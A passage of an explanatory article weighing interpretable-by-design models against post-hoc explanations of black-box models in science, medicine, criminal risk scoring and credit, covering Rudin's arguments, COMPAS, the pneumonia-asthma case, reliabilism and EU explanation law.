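# Interpretable-by-design models versus post-hoc explanation of black boxes in science

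## What makes a model transparent, opaque or explained afterwards

Scientists, doctors and judges increasingly use predictions that computers derive from data, such as where the ground will slide in an earthquake, which patient should go for a test, or who is likely to be arrested again. Some of these predictions come from models that a person can read from end to end, an approach called interpretable-by-design modelling. Others come from models that nobody can follow, so researchers have developed methods that produce an explanation after the model is finished, which is called post-hoc explanation. Supporters of the two approaches disagree about which one a scientific claim or a serious decision should rest on.

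### Models, loss and error

A predictive model is a function that takes in measurements, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns a prediction, such as the chance of a stroke. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write it as f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that have to come from past data. By this definition, Newton's law of gravity and a neural network with a billion parameters are both models. The three physicists hold that the two differ only in size and form.

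Training is the search for parameters that give a low loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. If the model predicts 18 degrees and the thermometer reads 20, a squared-error loss is 4. For yes-or-no predictions, the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The average loss on the data used for fitting is the training error. The average loss on data that the builder held back is the test error, which is nearly always the one that matters. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University explain that training error underestimates the error on new cases, especially for more flexible models. Gambhir and colleagues give the extreme case of a table that stores every past input with its outcome. Its training error is zero, but it is useless for any input not in the table. The field's working rule, as described in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging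 science of machine learning benchmarks*, is that "Anything goes on the training set" and researchers rank models by their results on the test set.

### Two ways to be a black box

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a paper that did much to start the present argument, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that its owner keeps secret. Deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of calculation, are usually black boxes because of their complexity. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, is a black box because the company that owns it keeps it secret. Experts designed it from surveys, and Rudin judges from its documentation that people could understand it if the company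 published it.

How to make a model transparent depends on why it is opaque. Publishing the formula would make COMPAS transparent, but it would not help with a network whose code anyone can already download. Gambhir and colleagues compare such a network to a pseudo-random number generator, whose output one could predict in principle, but not in practice, by working through every step.

Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the model. Under the definition in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a model can be a black box to a developer who cannot trace its computation, a scientist who cannot find the scientific idea behind it, or a lay user who cannot make everyday sense of it. A model could be transparent to one of them and opaque to the other two.

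### Models that people can read

An interpretable-by-design model is one whose builder restricted its form, before or during training, so that people can follow how it reaches its output. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, put the usual set-up as an optimisation problem. Among all models f of a chosen kind, find the one that minimises

(1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f),

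where the zᵢ are the n training cases and C sets how much accuracy the builder would give up for readability. Suppose the penalty is the number of rules in the model and C is 0.01. Then an extra rule earns its place only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. The builder can add hard constraints too, for instance that predicted risk must never fall as a patient gets older.

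The right penalty depends on the field. For tabular data, where each column is a meaningful quantity, a short model is usually easier to read than a long one. But using only four pixels would not make an image classifier readable. Rudin therefore gives no single definition and instead describes a spectrum, from models in which a person can see how all the variables work together to models with one mild constraint. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, likewise judge the relevance of an interpretation by its audience. Experts disagree about where a given model falls on this spectrum. Gambhir and colleagues count ensembles of decision trees, which pool the outputs of many trees, as fairly interpretable, while the earthquake engineers discussed below treat them as black boxes.

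Several kinds of model sit near the readable end.

A scoring system adds up whole-number points. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one for sleep apnea, a disorder of breathing during sleep. It gives 4 points for being 60 or over, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 for an index of at least 40, and −6 for being female. Patients who score above 1 are sent for testing. A woman of 65 with high blood pressure and an index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so she would be tested. Without high blood pressure, she would score 0 and would not be. Doctors can do this in their heads, but building a good scoring system is much harder. The obvious method, rounding the coefficients of an ordinary regression, can lose information. For example, 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 become 5, 6, 0, 0, 0, which removes the combined contribution of the small terms. Newer algorithms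 search over the whole numbers directly, but they need far more computation.

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first one that applies determines the prediction. Rudin gives a complete one that an algorithm called CORELS produced from Florida arrest records. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years; otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest; otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest; otherwise, predict no arrest. A man of 40 with three prior offences meets none of the conditions, so the model predicts no arrest.

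Unlike a rule list, a decision tree branches. A small tree for predicting frost might start with the question "Is the sky clear?" "No" leads to a leaf marked "no frost", and "yes" leads to a second question, whether the temperature at dusk is below five degrees, with a leaf for each answer. The standard algorithm for growing a tree is greedy, meaning that it picks the best question for the top, then the best for each branch, and never revises an earlier choice. This can make the tree less accurate and harder to read. On a benchmark called Monk 2, Rudin and colleagues compare a 16-leaf tree from the greedy method CART with a 9-leaf tree from GOSDT, an algorithm that optimises the tree as a whole. The smaller tree classified 73.2% of the test cases correctly and the larger one 69.4%. A disappointing tree may therefore result from the search method rather than from a limitation of trees in general.

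A generalised additive model, or GAM, gives each variable a curve of its own and adds up the results:

y = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Here b is a constant and each fᵢ can take any shape, so the risk from age might stay flat until 50 and then climb steeply. Because the curves only add, a reader can plot each one and see everything that variable does. For yes-or-no outcomes y is a score in log-odds, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−y)) turns into a probability. A sum of separate curves cannot express a case in which two variables matter only in combination, so many GAMs include a few terms for pairs:

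y = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each pair term is a surface that one can plot as a heat map. The scoring system above is a very simple GAM whose curves are all step functions with whole-number heights.

The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a GAM with pair terms whose curves come from boosted decision trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the first implementation in *InterpretML*. Training starts from a constant. The algorithm fits a very small one-variable tree to the remaining errors and adds a small fraction of that tree to the model. It repeats this for each variable in turn, often cycling through them all thousands of times. The steps are so small that the order of the variables hardly matters. Because each tree uses a single variable, all the trees for age, for example, add up to one curve, which works as a lookup table. The algorithm next tests each pair of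 variables against the remaining errors and trains terms for the most promising pairs in the same way. Finally, it shifts every curve so that its average is zero. Without that step, many different sets of curves could give the same predictions, since raising the age curve by 3 and lowering the constant by 3 would leave every prediction unchanged.

Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, work through a small sum. With a constant of 0, the first variable contributes −0.36, the second 0.13 and the pair 0.25. The total is 0.02, a probability just over one half, so the prediction is "yes". (The paper prints the total as −0.02 and so arrives at "no", a slip that any reader can catch because the whole calculation is on the page.)

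An equation is the most compact of these forms. Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², has one parameter to fit, G. Anyone who knows some algebra can see that doubling the distance quarters the force and that the formula gives absurd answers as r approaches zero. Physicists have usually written such equations themselves, whereas symbolic regression uses a computer to search for a formula that fits the data.

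Some neural networks also count as interpretable by design, because their builders force the prediction through a step that people can inspect, such as scores on named concepts. But a model can belong to an interpretable class and still be hard to understand. *BAM* (2026) reports that the surfaces in GAMs with pair terms tend to grow too complex for anyone to audit.

### Explanations added afterwards

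A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model produced by a separate method that leaves the model unchanged. Local methods explain a single prediction, and global methods describe the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. A local surrogate, of which LIME is the best-known kind, is a simple model fitted to imitate the black box near one case. Shapley-value attribution, usually computed with the software SHAP, divides a prediction among the input variables according to a rule from cooperative game theory. A saliency map marks the pixels of an image to which the output is most sensitive. Distillation trains a small, readable model to copy the original across all inputs.

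All of these raise the question of whether the account is true of the model, which hardly comes up for a five-line scoring system. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce output that reads well, but nothing ties that output to what the classifier computed. The worst case they consider is a judge who mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a risk score for the real one. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out. There is still no settled way to measure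 it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on indirect tests whose results vary between tasks and models.

Rudin argues for interpretable models because they supply their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming this faithfulness without checking it. Researchers had called attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight some words over others, inherently interpretable, but later experiments cast doubt on whether the weights reflected the model's reasoning. The warning applies most to neural networks with a readable part built in. A rule list's explanation cannot differ from its calculation, because both are the same few lines.

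### Explaining a model and explaining the world

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. Rudin notes in passing that "explanation" in this literature means an account of how the model works, not of how nature works. The earthquake study by Hsiao and colleagues shows how much the two can differ.

Researchers trained an explainable boosting machine (EBM) on 70% of a dataset of 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake to predict lateral spreading, the sideways slide of ground that shaking has softened. The model had five input variables, and the researchers could inspect its curve for each variable and its surface for each of the ten pairs. On the curve for groundwater depth, water less than 0.7 metres down lowered the predicted risk. According to soil mechanics, it should raise the risk, because shallow groundwater saturates more of the soil that can liquefy.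 Only 21 training sites had water that shallow, and just 2 of them had spread, probably because of something the dataset left out, such as soil type. The curve accurately showed what the model had learned, but the relationship was physically wrong. The model's transparency let the researchers see the error and redraw the curve by hand, but they needed knowledge from outside the model to recognise it as an error. Their corrections reduced accuracy by 4–5%.

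### A disputed vocabulary

Gambhir and colleagues, writing as physicists, distinguish interpretability from explainability. Interpretability concerns a model's structure, whether one can understand or approximate how it gets from input to output. Explainability concerns its scientific content, whether one can connect what the model has learned to existing knowledge of the field. Newton's law of gravitation would be just as interpretable with a wrong value of G. The standard formulas for how dark matter is distributed in a galaxy's halo are interpretable but only partly explained, since everyone can read them but nobody can derive their particular shape. For Rudin, an explainable model is a black box with a second model attached to account for it, and explainability is what people settle for when they lack interpretability. In the physicists' usage, explainability is harder to achieve than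 interpretability and more valuable.

They concede that it is still an open question whether their definitions are good, and the wider field hasn't agreed on definitions either. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, some reverse the order, and others, including Jacovi and Goldberg, use the words interchangeably. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 practitioners took interpretability to mean understanding a model's inner workings. This disagreement is a practical problem in medicine because, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out, a regulator has to know what a specific claim about a model means.

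From here on, "transparent" and "interpretable by design" both describe a model whose restricted form lets people follow it. A "black box" is a model too complex for people to follow, unless the text mentions secrecy. "Explanation" alone means a post-hoc account of a model, while a claim about nature is called a "claim about nature".

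## The case for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

Decisions about parole, medical treatment or loans can ruin somebody's life if they go wrong. Rudin argues that people who make such decisions should use a model they can read rather than a black box with an explanation attached. Rudin raises five objections to explained black boxes: that their supposed extra accuracy is a myth, that the explanations misdescribe the model, that they leave out too much, that nobody can properly combine a black box's output with information from outside its database, and that complicated inputs make mistakes more likely. The objection about accuracy matters most, because if black boxes were much better at predicting who will die, a hospital might reasonably accept the other problems.

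### The accuracy trade-off

DARPA, the American defence research agency, included a chart in its call for proposals on explainable AI that showed more accurate learning methods as harder to explain. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. It is also unclear which algorithms one would compare to produce it. Comparing a decision tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would partly measure 34 years of progress in computing.

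Rudin's own claim is narrower than the word "myth" suggests. It is that on data with meaningful columns, after careful preparation, simple classifiers often do about as well as complex ones. Deep networks do have a large lead on images, though Rudin thinks that even there builders can add some readability without losing accuracy. (Why a simple model should exist that keeps up is the subject of the Rashomon set argument, which has its own section below.)

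The best-documented example is a contest that the credit-scoring company FICO ran in 2018. Entrants were asked to build a complicated black box and explain how it worked, according to Rudin and Radin's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). Rudin's team broke the rules and submitted an interpretable model instead. The team expected most algorithms to perform almost equally well because all 23 variables in the data were already meaningful to lenders (*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, 2018).

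*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the model, which uses data from about 10,000 applications for home equity credit to predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The model sorts the variables into ten groups, such as past delinquency or length of credit history, and gives points for each threshold that an applicant falls below. For example, an applicant whose "external risk estimate" is 33 falls below all four thresholds for that variable. After subtracting a baseline of 1.094, the applicant's score is 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799. The model turns each group's points into a probability of default, and a weighted sum of the ten probabilities gives the final one. Where lenders know which way a variable should affect risk, the builders constrained the points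 to match, so a longer credit history can never make an applicant look riskier.

The table compares this model with some competing models, averaged over ten rounds of testing on held-out applicants. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, so guessing scores 0.5. "Thresholds" means the competing model received the same threshold variables as the readable model.

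| Model | Accuracy, original variables | Accuracy, thresholds | AUC, thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable two-layer model | – | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Single decision tree (CART) | 70.2% | 71.2% | 0.771 |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% | 0.757 |

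The readable model's lead of 0.6 percentage points over XGBoost is too small to count as a win, since accuracy varied by about two points between rounds, but it clearly didn't lose. Choosing good thresholds mattered more than choosing an algorithm, and it helped every model in the table. The comparison calls for some caution because the readable model's builders ran it. A random forest combines many trees and normally beats a single tree, so its poor result here may mean that they spent little effort on tuning the black boxes.

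Rudin came to this view through an earlier project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, including its manholes. The team turned inspection reports, free-text repair tickets and accounting records about cables that went back to the 1890s into models that the power company could understand and work with. Rudin calls them "tiny models" in Quanta Magazine's *Cynthia Rudin Builds AI That Humans Can Understand* (2023). On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The larger gains came from reading a model, noticing a problem, correcting the data and fitting again. This exposed faults in the dataset and false assumptions about how the records had been produced, and the most accurate models at the end were short and used meaningful variables.

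If that experience is typical, making a model readable improves its predictions rather than worsening them, because it leads to better data. We can't easily tell whether it is, because Rudin gives no figure for the improvement and no second team went through the same cycle with a black box and explanation tools. Rudin also reports never having met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box in work across healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, though this is one researcher's experience.

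### COMPAS against three rules

Rudin's main example of an unnecessary black box is COMPAS, a secret score for predicting re-arrest. The three-rule list from the CORELS algorithm, quoted in the previous section, has similar rates of true and false positives and negatives to COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The rule list is free and uses only age, sex and the number of prior offences, whereas COMPAS requires a software licence and, by Rudin's count, more than 130 facts about a person. CORELS took less than a minute to find the list and prove that no other rule list does better on a combined measure of training error and length.

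Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, reached a similar result with a different method. They found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and that a linear formula with two inputs nearly matched it. All of these predictors were right for roughly two people in three, so matching COMPAS was a fairly low standard.

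COMPAS is also not typical of black boxes. Experts designed it by hand, so matching it is little evidence of how a rule list would fare against a neural network. For that comparison, Rudin relies on other studies, in which standard machine learning and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well across many definitions and types of crime. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also identifies a processing mistake in the Florida data, which come from the news organisation ProPublica. Most later studies seem to have repeated the mistake, so exact percentages from Broward County deserve some suspicion.

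### Mistakes on the form and facts that are not on it

Clerks enter the answers for COMPAS by hand. Rudin considers the case where each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a form with 130 entries has no errors is then 0.99¹³⁰, or about 0.27, so about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake. For a rule list with three entries, the share is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%.

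Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, put the number of entries at up to 137, but Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, said in its reply to Dressel and Farid that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the questionnaire measures a person's needs. With six entries, about 6% of forms would contain a mistake. Mistakes also differ in their effect. One wrong answer out of 130 may hardly change a score, while a wrong count of prior offences can reverse the prediction of a three-rule list.

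If a model uses only three inputs, a prisoner can check them and see what the result would have been if one had been different. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* describes how a parole board denied a Mr Rodríguez parole based on an erroneous COMPAS score. Because the formula was secret, he could not calculate how much the error had affected his score.

The same secrecy causes trouble for judges, who often have information that a model doesn't use. COMPAS doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to combine that with the COMPAS score themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A short scoring system avoids the problem. One that Rudin reproduces has five lines, including one point for being 18 to 24 at release and one for having at least two prior arrests. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests scores 2, which corresponds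 to a 73.1% chance of arrest within three years. A judge can see that the current crime is not among the five lines, and can therefore weigh it separately without counting anything twice.

In a large neural network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others. A judge who learned that the network ignores the seriousness of the crime would therefore struggle to work out how far to adjust its answer, even with full access to the code.

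### The fidelity dilemma

Rudin argues that explanations misdescribe the model and leave out too much. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS illustrates the first problem. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to them even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and race is correlated with both age and criminal history in these data. A linear model can therefore give weight to race because it cannot fit the nonlinear effects of the other two variables, even if COMPAS never uses race. Rudin's objection does not apply to ProPublica's other main finding, which requires only scores and outcomes, with no assumptions about the formula. African Americans who committed no further crimes were nearly twice as likely as whites to be wrongly labeled "high risk", as reported in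 Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software* (2017).

Explanations can also leave out important information. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog. One marks the pixels that count as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other those for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which makes the method look more informative than it is. Chen and colleagues describe a similar problem in credit reports. A person can be praised for using little credit and warned about having fewer than five open accounts, yet still not know whether opening another account would help.

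The general argument behind these examples is that no explanation of a black box can be good enough. Its steps are as follows.

1. An explanation either matches what the black box computes in every case or fails to match it in some.
2. If it matches in every case, it is itself a readable model that does the same job, and nobody needs the black box.
3. If it fails in some cases, it gives a false account of the model in those cases.
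4. The person who relies on the explanation cannot tell which cases these are.
5. Nobody should trust an explanation that might be false in the case at hand, or trust a black box on the strength of it. (This premise carries the weight.)
6. So an explanation either makes the black box unnecessary or gives no good reason to trust it.

The first three steps are nearly true by definition, and the fourth is usually true in practice. The fifth is a judgement about how much error people should accept. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. A tenth of such explanations are wrong, and Rudin concludes that one can trust neither them nor the model. But people rely on many instruments that are sometimes wrong, as long as they know roughly how often and how serious a mistake would be. An engineer looking for faults across 10,000 predictions might find a 90%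 explanation very useful. A prisoner who wants to know why the board refused parole has only one case, and a one-in-ten chance that the stated reason is false seems far too high. The dilemma is therefore strongest for individual decisions with serious consequences, which are Rudin's concern. Defenders of black boxes also reply that trust need not come from explanations, an argument the next section discusses.

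Rudin accepts simplified accounts of a model but would prefer to call them "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. The FICO entry includes some of these summaries. In one, an applicant learns that the model predicted default for all 594 past applicants whose average account age was under 48 months. The summary is true of every past case it covers, but it doesn't describe how the model reached its predictions. Rudin's worry about the word "explanation", given in slides for the Philadelphia Fed, is that explaining a black box "gives it unnecessary authority".

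### Pneumonia and asthma

The most famous case for readable models comes from medicine. In the 1990s Gregory Cooper and colleagues compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method learned readable rules from the same records, and one rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

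Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthmatics in the records really did die of pneumonia less often than other patients. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment more than offset their added risk. If a hospital had used predictions based on these records to decide whom to admit, it would have sent asthmatics home without the care that was keeping them alive.

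The neural network had learned from the same patients and presumably picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma, but they worried that it might contain similar patterns that no readable rule had revealed. They judged the network too risky to use with patients and chose logistic regression instead, despite its lower accuracy.

Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural networks in the 1990s, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They fitted a generalised additive model with pair terms, a forerunner of the explainable boosting machine, to records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. It reached an AUC of 0.858, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest. The model's graphs showed the asthma effect, along with a similar drop in risk for patients with a history of chest pain. Because the terms are added together,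 an expert can remove or redraw the one for asthma without changing the rest of the model.

Ordinary testing would not have caught this problem. The asthma rule was correct as a forecast of who dies under the usual care, so removing it would have lowered the model's score on held-out patients. The rule was wrong only as a guide to who needs care. The case is strong evidence that a model needs more than a good test result.

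It is less clear that the model had to be readable by design. Someone with medical knowledge had to recognise the rule as dangerous, and a post-hoc method might have shown a doctor the same pattern. Rudin more or less grants this in a similar case, a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some images. The word described the X-ray machine, not the patient's lungs. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem.

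### What Rudin would require, and what the law requires

Rudin sees the main obstacle as commercial. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its business to a rule list that anyone can copy, and it does not suffer the consequences when a wrong score lengthens someone's prison sentence. Rudin's stronger proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would let organisations introduce black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. To replace the lost licence fees, Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model that then becomes public. Rudin also admits that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies away from work that would benefit society, and that good interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build.

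Under the stronger proposal, as Rudin, Chen and colleagues describe it, the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. They expect that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify for high-stakes decisions. But failing to find such a model doesn't prove that none exists, since the search may have been poor. A regulator would also have to define "similar". In the FICO results, a gap of half a percentage point would be within the noise. The weaker proposal avoids both difficulties and would at least force companies to try to build an interpretable model.

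European law requires explanations of some automated decisions, but it does not require interpretable models. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself such a decision if a company "draws strongly" on it. Rudin had complained that nobody knew whether the explanations owed under the GDPR had to be faithful. The Court partly answered this in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian who was refused a phone contract worth €10 a month. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports that the person must be given a description of the procedure and principles "actually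 applied" that lets them understand which data went into the decision and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, so even a published formula would need some commentary. The EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision, starting on 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk, along with their makers' duties. For uses such as employment, essential services and the courts, these will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and it is uncertain how much use anyone can make of the new right before then. The GDPR may also change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026)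 reports that amendments to it were still before the Council and the European Parliament in July 2026.

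## The case for accurate black boxes, tested and explained afterwards

The philosopher Alex John London would have a hospital use a black box if it is the most accurate model available and has been properly tested, whereas Rudin would have the hospital look harder for an interpretable one. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure how lithium stabilizes mood. They prescribed both drugs because they knew that patients got better. London argued in 2019 that the same kind of evidence should be enough for a model.

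### Trusting what works

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers know most of the causes that keep a bridge standing, so their explanations deserve trust. Doctors know much less about the causes of disease, and plausible explanations have often misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people were getting cancer and dying more often than the control group.

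On this view, a hospital that rejects a more accurate model because it is opaque may be letting patients die for an explanation of little value. London writes that, without firm evidence of a benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote this line in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2022) to dispute it.

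London wants regulators to approve a model for one task, much as they approve a drug for one illness, and only after developers have tested it on data from several places and compared it with usual care in a trial. In the pneumonia case, London thinks the mistake would have been to use the network to decide who needs care, a task nobody had tested it for. That seems correct, but a trial of that task could have exposed the problem only by sending some asthmatics home, whereas a doctor who read the rule could see the danger before any patient was at risk.

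In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) reach a similar conclusion by comparing black boxes to MRI scanners. They think doctors can take responsibility for using a black box, as doctors already do for scanners whose inner workings they don't fully understand. They also doubt that explanation methods help much. If a heatmap is meant to show which parts of a mole led a network to diagnose skin cancer, the doctor needs some reason to believe it, since it came from a second algorithm that is usually opaque too.

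Their alternative is computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a result if it came from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Developers can test whether a process is reliable by comparing its output with known solutions and experimental data, and by checking whether a result depends on the important features of the model or on some accident of how they built it. The successes and failures of similar systems also count as evidence, as does the judgement of experts. A doctor who uses a system for calculating chemotherapy doses could trust a dose on these grounds without seeing how the system arrived at it.

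Durán and Jongsma accept that trusting a result doesn't settle what to do about it. If a reliable system warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately while another, concerned about side effects, waits for symptoms. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of the case for reliabilism compelling but still see reasons for fear, because doctors must decide how to act as well as what to believe.

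Reliability also has to mean more than accuracy. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) discusses a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It reached an AUC of 0.954 on about 1,850 ID photographs. When they retrained it on random labels, it did no better than guessing, which they took as evidence that the original result was not overfitting. Durán still judges the system unreliable, because what counts as a crime depends on law and social circumstances, and no science connects it with the curve of a person's mouth. Durán therefore adds two kinds of evidence to technical performance: whether the model fits established scientific knowledge, and whether it withstands scrutiny by the research community.

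This makes reliabilism more plausible, but it also brings it closer to Rudin's position. To judge whether a model fits established science, people need some idea of what information it uses. They could reject the face classifier from the description of its task alone. But the X-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable" had a sensible task and sensible images, so someone had to find out what it was using or test it at a hospital that labelled its X-rays differently.

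### From accuracy to lives saved

Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that a more accurate model may not help patients more, because patients benefit only through what doctors do with its output. As a made-up example, suppose that 200 of a hospital's patients have a dangerous disease, and that prompt treatment saves one life for every two patients treated. A black box flags 95% of the 200, or 190 patients, and a readable model flags 90%, or 180.

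| What doctors do | Lives saved with the black box | Lives saved with the readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every alert from either model | 95 | 90 |
| Act on 80% of the black box's alerts and 90% of the readable model's | 76 | 81 |
| Act on every alert, and also spot 60% of the patients whom the readable model missed | 95 | 96 |

The first row is London's case, in which choosing the readable model costs five lives. In the second row, doctors ignore more of the alerts that they can't understand, and the order reverses. Leaving aside false alarms and any missed patients whom doctors spot for themselves, the black box does better only if

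s_B × a_B > s_R × a_R,

where s is the share of ill patients that a model flags, a is the share of its alerts that doctors act on, and B and R stand for the black box and the readable model. If doctors act on every alert from the readable model, the black box loses its lead once they ignore more than 10 of its 190 alerts, or about one in 19. A wider gap in accuracy is harder to cancel. If the readable model flagged only 140 of the patients, doctors would have to ignore more than a quarter of the black box's alerts before it did worse.

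In the third row, doctors who can see how the readable model reached its answer notice some of its mistakes. The readable model missed 20 patients and the black box missed 10, so if doctors catch half of the readable model's misses and none of the black box's, 10 patients are missed with either model.

Psychologists have found some evidence for the behaviour in the second row. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after watching it perform well, a tendency called algorithm aversion. According to Hatherley and colleagues, it is most common among experts in the field, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find the algorithm opaque. If doctors won't use a black box, its designers have a reason to build something readable, even if the doctors are simply prejudiced. Some doctors may also have little need for the extra accuracy. In a study by Carrie Cai and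 colleagues, some pathologists wanted a model only to point them to suspicious regions, which they would then judge for themselves.

People can also trust a model too much. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) cites experiments in which faulty diagnoses from algorithms misled clinicians, with junior clinicians especially likely to defer. Readable models may not fully solve this. Grote also cites research in which people struggled to notice glitches even in quite simple readable models, because they had too much information to take in. The 60% in the table may therefore be optimistic.

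When Hatherley and colleagues wrote in 2022, there was little evidence that even the most accurate medical systems improved patients' health. That is a problem for London's argument, but it doesn't favour readable models either, since they cite no trial in which patients did better with one. They don't want to ban black boxes, but they conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy is as unjustified as one for simplicity. The arithmetic supports this conclusion, because which model is better depends on how doctors behave.

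### Why a model is not quite like a drug

Grote raises a different problem with the comparison to drugs. If a drug trial includes enough kinds of patients, doctors often assume that the drug will work about as well outside the trial (though philosophers of science dispute how far this holds). But a model may do worse in another hospital in the same city, because that hospital uses different cameras, labels its data differently or treats different patients. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting in a hospital in Thailand left it unable to grade many images.

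Networks also learn shortcuts. Grote describes a study of models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on text printed on the image, the edges of the picture or the position of the patient's shoulders. Larger and more varied training sets help, but privacy rules make them hard to assemble in medicine.

London's proposals partly meet this objection, since they include testing in several settings and auditing a model after its introduction. Distribution shift affects readable models too, but Grote thinks deep networks are more vulnerable because they take in so many input variables. An auditor who can read a model may also notice a shortcut before the model fails. A single successful trial is still weaker evidence for a network than for a pill. London's standard would therefore mean repeating some tests whenever a hospital buys new cameras or begins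 to treat a different population, which would remove much of the convenience of using a black box.

### Explanations as idealised models

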